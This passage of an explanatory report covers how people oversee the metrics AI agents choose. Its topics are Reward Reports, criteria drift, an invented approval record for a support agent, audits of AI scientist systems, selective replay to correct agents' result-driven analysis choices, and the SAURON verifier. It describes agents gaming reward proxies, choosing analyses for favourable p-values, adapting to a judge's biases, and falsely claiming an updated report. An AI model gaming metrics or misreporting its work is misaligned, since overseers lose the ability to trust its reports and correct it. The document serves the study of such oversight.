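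- *Known failure modes* include earlier cases in the same field where a system gamed its reward.
- *Update triggers* are events that require a fresh look, such as a metric leaving its safe range or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit.
- The *changelog* records each change, its date and the reason for it.

The distinction between performance and oversight metrics is probably the most valuable part. It requires designers to keep at least one metric that the system has no incentive to raise, and to explain why they kept it separate.

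An earlier paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposed writing the reports before a system goes into use. Gilbert and colleagues made them continuous, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also describes them as a way to keep assessing a system after deployment. As an example, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve from users' feedback and released in August 2022. Meta had already published the language model and its model cards. The report added questions such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto operating it publicly.

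A company could fill in the form honestly and still have a bad metric. The report is only a record and gives nobody the power to refuse a change, so a designer can change the reward first and write the entry later. The form also assumes that the designer knows why each metric is there. If an agent chooses its own metrics, software could automatically add a changelog entry whenever it switches, but the stated reason would still come from the agent, and someone would need to check it against what the agent did. Gilbert and colleagues argue for the form through worked examples, which show that people can complete it but not that it leads to better decisions.

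### People change their criteria when they see the work

A change plan and a Reward Report both depend on people knowing what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people trying to work that out with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of a language-model application. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the application's instructions, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, some in Python and some as instructions for a grading model. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

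Human approval of the criteria helped somewhat. The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without asking anyone.

| | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions: number of checks | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 39% | 39% |
| Notes from medical calls: number of checks | 3 | 5 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% |
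| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 10% | 10% |

The same researchers picked EvalGen's criteria and decided which outputs were good, so some agreement between the criteria and their judgments was likely. Even so, the approved checks missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs. A person can approve sensible criteria and still get checks that apply them poorly.

The main finding came from a study of nine software practitioners. Each had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for an application that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleased with the criteria EvalGen suggested. Taken alone, that result would seem to support approving measures in advance.

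Then they graded outputs, and five of the nine changed their minds about the criteria. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them started with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People find out what their criteria are by grading outputs, even though they need criteria to do the grading.

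Participants also used the same words to mean different things. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the application should not list Nike at all. Another was happy to have Nike listed as long as the "#" was gone. Both received the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only what the second participant meant. When the researchers asked participants whether the finished checks matched their grades, the median answer was 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

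Some of this drift is learning. A manager who approved "polite and accurate" and then reads an answer that is polite, accurate and useless has found a missing criterion. The move from "every" to "most" is harder to judge, because the original rule may have been too strict, or the participants may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. Language models that write a rubric while looking at an agent's work also tend to fit the criteria to the result.

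Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle the criteria. Their study is too small to establish this. It had nine experienced developers, nearly all worked on the same task, and few had time for a second round. But it shows that people can approve criteria with some enthusiasm and then revise them within the hour, so relying on a single approval of a written description seems unsafe.

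### Approving after a pilot

To allow for drift and still pre-specify the criteria, the approver can first grade real answers from a pilot, revising the criteria as often as necessary. The company then fixes the criteria and decides the question by applying them to new answers.

One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought everyone should look at 20 examples or more first. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the problem is. If a fault occurs in a share q of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

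1 − (1 − q)^n

An approver who reads 20 answers from a pilot has a 64% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 20, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects one in 100. The approver would have to read 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. A pilot will therefore reveal common problems but miss many rare ones, and some approved criteria will need to change later.

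*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling those changes by writing an agent's requirements as a contract and fixing the conditions for acceptance before anyone tries to improve the agent. If the requirements change for a good reason, the company issues a new version of the contract and reports the results under it separately. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, and the agent cannot edit the tests that decide whether it qualifies. The design dates from November 2026, and its benefits are untested.

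Keeping separate versions of the criteria lets overseers tell whether more answers pass because the work improved or because the test got easier. Suppose 120 of 200 answers pass under the old criteria, and 140 of the same answers pass under the new ones. The next month, 150 of 200 new answers pass under the new criteria. A chart would show a rise from 120 to 150, but 20 of those 30 extra passes come from the change in criteria.

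### An approval record for the support agent

The following invented record uses the figures from the earlier example. The company has checked the silence metric under reply policy A, and the agent may later propose other policies.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Target | Customers' problems solved |
| Proxy | Share of tickets with no reply from the customer within 72 hours |
| Approved use | Comparing reply policies, but not billing or judging staff |
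| Evidence | Under policy A, 75% of customers were silent and 70% of problems were solved |
| Known gaps | Customers who give up, who phone instead, or who open a new ticket |
| Second measure | A week after the last answer, staff phone randomly chosen customers until 200 have said whether their problem is solved. The agent cannot see the list or edit the results |
| Permitted changes | The agent may lengthen the 72 hours or count more kinds of ticket as unsolved, if it does so for every policy. Anything else needs a new approval |
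| Approver | R. Adeyemi, head of customer service |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or when the agent proposes a new reply policy, if that is sooner |
| Veto | The silence rate is more than 15 points above the solved rate from the calls |

The permitted changes can only lower the agent's score. Fewer customers stay silent for 96 hours than for 72, so an agent has no reason to lengthen the period unless it has found that the shorter one misses unsolved problems.

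The expiry rule covers the failure in the original example, where a check was correct under policy A but gave no information about policy B. When the agent proposes B, the approval lapses, and the company must try B on a limited number of customers and phone 200 of them. It should find a silence rate of about 88% and a solved rate of about 55%. The 33-point gap is well above the limit, so R. Adeyemi refuses approval.

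A veto rule should rarely be triggered by chance. Under policy A the true gap is 5 points. With 200 interviews, the solved rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance would push the measured gap above 15 points in roughly 1 in 1,000 checks. With 50 interviews, this would happen in about 6% of checks, and managers might learn to ignore the rule. A policy with a true gap of 20 points would trigger the veto in about 93% of checks with 200 interviews.

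Customers who don't answer the phone are a bigger problem than chance. Suppose staff call 200 people and reach 140, of whom 98 say their problem is solved. That is 70% of the people reached, but the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 49% to 79%. Calling more people until 200 have answered makes the sample larger but doesn't show what those who didn't answer would have said. The company should at least report how many people it failed to reach and try to contact some of them another way.

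The calls are also a proxy. Some customers will say yes to end the conversation, and the agent could influence all of them, even without the list, by closing every ticket with a line like "Great, that's solved!" So someone has to read a few of the conversations behind the answers.

The agent can help by drafting parts of the record, since it reads every ticket and may have more information about the gaps than the approver does. An approver who receives many drafts is more likely to read a short one carefully. But people should choose the second measure and the veto rule, because an agent that wrote those would again be setting the test for its own work.

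## Can overseers find and reverse a bad choice afterwards?

An approval record shows which measure people agreed to. Someone still has to check whether the system kept to it, and whether it made other choices that nobody thought to list. Some of those choices are visible in the system's logs, while others can be found only by running the system again on different data. By then the system may have acted on a bad measure for weeks, so overseers also need a way to repair what it did.

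### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues tested how well a language model could audit the two AI scientist systems from their experiments on selective reporting. The audit covered four faults: choosing flattering benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking the winner by its test score. For each fault, they collected 200 research projects, half with the fault and half without. They gave the auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rules for spotting that fault. It judged the projects once from the finished paper alone and once from the paper plus the system's logs and code.

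| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Faulty projects caught / sound ones flagged | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects caught / sound ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering benchmarks | 57.5% | 67% / 52% | 72.5% | 87% / 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 47% / 56% | 80.0% | 83% / 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 42% / 44% | 73.5% | 76% / 29% |
| Winner picked by test score | 53.5% | 32% / 25% | 70.0% | 67% / 27% |
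| All four | 51.4% | 47% / 44% | 74.0% | 78% / 30% |

Half the projects were faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the auditor did hardly better from the paper alone. The log also contains the rejected experiments, which a paper normally leaves out. Auditors can also use logs to clear a system of suspicion. Agent Laboratory's logs showed that it chose its metric in its first plan, before it had any results, so it could not have picked the metric for the score it produced.

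Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed 22% of the faulty projects and flagged 30% of the sound ones. The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where most projects are presumably sound. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, an auditor with these error rates would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct. Its warnings could help someone choose which projects to read first, but they would be too unreliable to justify rejecting a project.

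The experiment may also make auditing look easier than it is. Leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The auditor also knew which fault to look for, while a company checking an agent may not know what kind of bad choice the agent made. On the other hand, the auditor was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

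Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any research that an AI system produced. A company could reasonably ask for the same logs and code from the firm that built its support agent. But a log records only what the agent did with the data it had, so it cannot show which analysis the agent would have run if the data had been different.

### Replaying the agent

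Nobody can make a human analyst forget a dataset and start again, but resetting an agent is easy. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Their method, selective replay, has five steps:

1. The agent does its work on the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value. It also saves the code for that analysis.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the original.
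3. They run the saved code on every subsample and sort the subsamples into two groups. In the favourable group, the analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the one the agent reported. In the other group, it gives a larger one.
4. They reset the agent and give it one subsample at a time, with the original instructions and no memory of its earlier work.
5. They count how often the agent selects the same analysis again in each group.

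An agent will select an analysis equally often in both groups unless it picks the analysis for its result, in which case it will select it more often in the favourable group. The size of the difference determines the correction.

Let u be the p-value the agent reported, and P the p-value that the same analysis would give on a random dataset with no real effect. Let S be the event that the agent selects this analysis. An ordinary p-value is the probability that P is at most u. But readers see the analysis only when the agent selects it, so they need the probability among those occasions. Bayes' rule gives

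Pr(P ≤ u | S) = Pr(P ≤ u) · Pr(S | P ≤ u) / Pr(S)

If the test is sound and there is no effect, Pr(P ≤ u) is simply u. The corrected p-value is therefore

u · λ, where λ = Pr(S | P ≤ u) / Pr(S)

The ratio λ is how often the agent selects the analysis when the analysis looks favourable, divided by how often the agent selects it overall. In an invented case, an agent reports p = 0.03 and the replays give λ = 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.073, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

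That ratio comes from a real case, GPT-6-Luna's brief on immigration and the welfare state, where the correction did not overturn the finding. The agent had reported p = 0.0123. The researchers replayed it on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries, and it selected the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). With no real effect, a favourable dataset would turn up only 1.23% of the time, so the overall rate is

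0.0123 · 0.158 + 0.9877 · 0.064 = 0.065

The ratio of 0.158 to 0.065 is 2.42, and the corrected p-value is about 0.030. The agent chose its analysis partly for the result, but the evidence was strong enough to survive the correction.

The correction can also change which of two findings looks stronger. On the data about fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol reported p = 0.027 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported p = 0.041. Sol's ratio was 1.98, which raised its p-value to 0.053, while Claude's ratio was 1.00, so its p-value stayed at 0.041.

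### Does the correction work?

The researchers checked the method against a known answer by giving GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions and telling it exactly how to choose. Under each of three rules, it reported the same analysis of the full data, with p = 0.026. Because the rules were mechanical, the researchers could work out the right correction without the agent.

| The rule for choosing | Ratio from replays | Corrected p from replays | Exact answer |
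|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the analysis named in advance | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the analysis with the most negative result | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The original report would look identical in all three cases, yet under the third rule it contains almost no evidence.

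The method also removed most false findings when the agent chose freely. GPT-6-Luna had reported a significant result in 98% of datasets from the simulated employment programmes, which had no effect. After correction with 640 replays per analysis, 5.1% remained significant, close to the 5% that a sound test should give. On data from the three published studies with scrambled or imaginary treatments, the share fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

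Replay makes real effects harder to detect, however. In another set of simulations, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test fixed in advance found this effect in 78.8% of datasets, and the replay test found an effect in 49.5%. When the programme raised employment by 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. Running the agent's chosen analysis on fresh data would also have found an effect more often than replay, in 67.9% of datasets with the smaller effect and 98.0% with the larger one. So replay is most useful when nobody fixed the analysis in advance and new data would be slow or expensive to collect.

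Replaying the agent's choices also takes a lot of computing time. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. Checking the 102 analyses of data from published studies took 24,440 replays, or about 240 each. A company might pay for that before changing how it treats every customer, but not for a daily report. In 19 of 99 simulated analyses, the replays gave no answer because the agent never selected its original analysis again. The researchers counted these as not significant.

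The method rests on several assumptions:

- The user's instructions must not depend on the results. If a manager sees a weak result and asks for another look, replaying the agent does not replay the manager. That rules out the sessions at Meta in which experimenters kept asking for a better seven-day period.
- The agent must choose on small samples much as it does on the full data, and must select the analysis often enough for the replays to catch it. An instruction like "find me something interesting" may lead somewhere new every time.
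- The people, shops or countries in the data must be independent of one another. The current method does not cover time series, so it could not check a finding based on a sequence of days.
- The agent must describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent", which is awkward in a method for checking agents. For the restaurant data, they had a stronger model check the matches made by the weaker one.

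The replays also have to look like ordinary work. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the data description didn't match the file, and they spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then changed the description to match each subsample.

Even when all of this holds, replay corrects only for luck in a score, not for the gap between the metric and the target. If a new policy makes more of the support agent's customers stop replying, the corrected p-value may be tiny whether or not their problems were solved.

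### Why agents' own corrections fall short

The usual corrections for running many tests multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests. They take far less compute than hundreds of replays, and they work if someone fixed the list of tests in advance and included every analysis the agent might have reported. Many agents already apply such corrections, but they count only the tests they ran, and that number depends on what they saw.

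On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers replayed the agent on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Between a quarter and a third of the replays chose an analysis outside the original 26, and together the replays chose 129 different analyses. The original list was therefore too incomplete to justify the correction, even though correcting for it made the result non-significant. Replay gave a p-value of 0.053, because it adjusts only for how much the choice of this one analysis depended on the data.

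Agents are also inconsistent about when they correct for multiple tests. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 real effects, while a correction based on how the agent behaves when there is no effect kept 39. Some findings with nearly the same evidence passed or failed depending on whether the agent had made a correction.

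### A judge that did not guide the work

When no p-value is available, as with a support answer or a research summary, overseers often rely on a language model as the judge. They should not report the final result using the same judge that guided the system's improvements. Ren and colleagues warn that the system will probably adapt to that judge's biases, and they recommend using either a more capable model or the same model with a different rubric for the final report.

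Asking the first judge to grade its accepted answers again in the same way won't reveal the bad ones. In an invented example, a support agent rewrites each answer until a judge accepts it, and 60 of the 1,000 accepted answers are bad. The judge was wrong about all 60, so it would accept them again. A second judge that normally catches 80% of bad answers might catch only 30 of these, because it shares some of the first judge's weaknesses. It will find more if the two share fewer weaknesses, which is a reason to choose a model from another company or have people check some of the answers.

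Two judges can even disagree about whether the work is improving, as they did late in the rubric-dropout experiment.

The second judge also becomes less independent with repeated use. If developers keep whichever version scores best with it each week, they are also selecting for versions that benefit from its mistakes, just as an AutoML system would if it used its test set to choose a model. Overseers therefore need to use the second judge rarely or replace it from time to time.

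Ren and colleagues also want reports to give the judge's budget separately from the agent's. A judge that can open more files or run more checks may score the same work differently, so a reader who doesn't know the judge's budget may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent. They suggest comparing the judge with executable tests or human review on a subset of cases where possible. For the support agent, this could mean calling some of the customers whose problems the judge marked as solved.

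### Checking claims against evidence

A separate judge can still go wrong by believing the agent's account of its own work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a personal assistant agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied that it had updated the report. The saved report put Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A judge that read only the reply would have had no reason to object.

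Their verifier, SAURON, was published in October 2026 and divides the work between several model calls. An investigator searches the log and the final state of the files, then proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate checker compares each claim with its source, using ordinary code for exact claims, such as a stored value, and a model for claims that need interpretation. That model sees only the claim and the cited passage, not the investigator's reasoning. The investigator's verdict counts only if claims that passed this check support it, and each verdict comes with a list of its evidence.

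To test the verifier, SAURON, the researchers planted faults in runs of a personal assistant, such as made-up claims, shortcuts aimed at the evaluation, and file saves that silently failed. Each of the 637 faulty runs had a clean version for comparison. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Checking a run took about 30 seconds and cost about 21 cents. If 10% of runs were faulty, 84% of its warnings would be right.

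Two other verifiers did not match this even with access to the log. With the full log, one caught 84% of the faults and flagged 13% of the clean runs, and the other caught 74% and flagged 7%. For faults where the agent's claims conflicted with the saved files, both flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. SAURON's advantage seems to come from comparing the two sources.

SAURON did less well on mistakes that nobody had planted. In a public collection of agent logs where people had marked the errors, it located on average 73% of the errors in logs from general assistant tasks and 43% in logs from software tasks. It got both the location and the type of error right for 44% and 10%, respectively. These results were better than the other verifiers' but well below 97%. Sanayei and colleagues say they have not shown that the method withstands an agent trained to exploit it, and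 that text written by an agent can still mislead the models doing the checking.

SAURON grades work against criteria that somebody else supplies. If a criterion is "at least 85% of customers are silent after 72 hours", the verifier could have excellent evidence that the work meets it, even though the metric is a bad one. To catch a bad choice, the criteria have to cover the choice itself. For example, they could require that the agent used the approved metric, included every day, and did not change the metric after seeing results. A verifier can check all three in a good log.

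It is harder to look up whether a metric was suitable. SAURON's judgments differed from people's on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about what had happened. Better evidence is unlikely to settle such disagreements, so somebody has to decide what the criterion was for.

### Can a person exercise a real veto?

The power to refuse a measure does little good if a person cannot tell a bad measure from a good one. Passi and Singh feared that users of agents would be in this position. Experienced users also tend to stop approving each action, as many experienced Claude Code users did.

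Reviewing measures should be easier to sustain than reviewing actions, because measures change far less often. A manager who cannot read 1,000 tickets a week can still spend an hour reviewing the metric that governs all of them. She will need more than the agent's report, though. The audit experiment did not involve human reviewers, but a person probably could not find information missing from a paper by reading the paper alone.

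A reviewer's approval rate is a poor guide to whether the review works. A manager who approves 90% of an agent's proposals may have a good agent, or she may be approving them without checking. Frequent refusals don't prove that a reviewer is careful either. In the SAURON experiment, one of the verifiers, when it had no access to the log, flagged 51% of the faulty runs but also 68% of the clean ones.

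The same paired design could test human reviewers. Suppose a company slips 40 test proposals into a manager's queue over a year. Twenty contain a known fault, such as a metric that ignores customers who phone, and the other 20 are matching versions without the fault. If she refuses 12 of the faulty proposals and 2 of the sound ones, her refusal rates differ by 50 percentage points, and the review is catching some of the faults. If she refuses 2 of each, she approves 90% overall and the review only adds delay. The company should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, and it must ensure that no test proposal can take effect.

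If a reviewer does badly on this test, the company should first look at her working conditions. She may have had only two minutes per proposal, no access to the tickets, or a boss who complained whenever she delayed one. A list of evidence like SAURON's would help with the lack of time, because she could open just the few sources that matter.

### Refusing, stopping and undoing

"Veto" can mean refusing a measure before the system uses it, stopping its use later, or undoing decisions the system already made based on it. A company may be able to refuse a measure before it is used, but not to undo decisions already based on one.

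Refusing a new measure is the least harmful of these options, because no customer has felt its effect yet and the company loses only what the measure might have gained. Once a measure is in use, stopping it requires a replacement. If the only control is a switch that turns off the whole support agent, a manager who suspects the measure is flawed has to choose between bad answers and no answers, and she will probably wait for more evidence. A better control returns the agent to the last approved measure and reply policy while the service continues, which is possible only if the company kept both.

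The company also has to find everywhere else the metric is used, because replacing it in one program leaves the other uses in place. Managers may have copied the silence rate into a staff bonus scheme, and another agent may use it to decide which products need better instructions.

Undoing a bad choice is much harder. Suppose the support agent used reply policy B for three weeks, at 1,000 tickets a week, before anyone stopped it. It solved 1,650 problems, whereas policy A would have solved 2,100. The company cannot use the metric to identify the customers who lost out, because solved and abandoned problems were recorded the same way. It can write to all 2,640 customers who went silent and offer to reopen their tickets. At least 990 of them still had a problem. By then, some will have bought a replacement elsewhere or missed the refund deadline. Reopening the ticket will help them only if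 the company also extends the deadline or pays them back.

Correcting the figures does not correct the decisions. When Zendesk recalculated its old resolution rates, the answers customers had already received did not change. Similarly, replacing cost with a better proxy can help a health-care program's future patients, but it cannot give earlier patients the nursing visits they missed.

If the system has learned from its bad measure, the effects may also remain after people remove the measure. Ren and colleagues distinguish changes to the structure around a model, such as its instructions, memory and tools, from changes to the model's own parameters. Changes to the surrounding structure are usually easier to reverse. If the support agent saved a note that long answers full of links work well, anyone who finds the note can delete it. If the company trained the model on conversations that the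 metric had labelled "solved", it will probably have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat any useful training done since then.

Some systems can undo their own changes. One example in the survey is the success-story algorithm, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It reversed changes that a program had made to itself unless they led to a lasting acceleration in reward. This protects against changes that fail by the system's own measure, but a change that raises the score on a bad measure would stay in place. People therefore still need a way to order a reversal when the score looks good.

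To make any of this possible, the company has to record which version of the measure each decision used and what the system did as a result. It can also limit what the agent may do while a measure is new. During the first month, for example, the agent could close tickets as long as customers could reopen them with one click, but a person would handle expired refund claims and any deletion of customers' files. The company could lift those limits once its phone calls to customers show that silence still indicates a solved problem.
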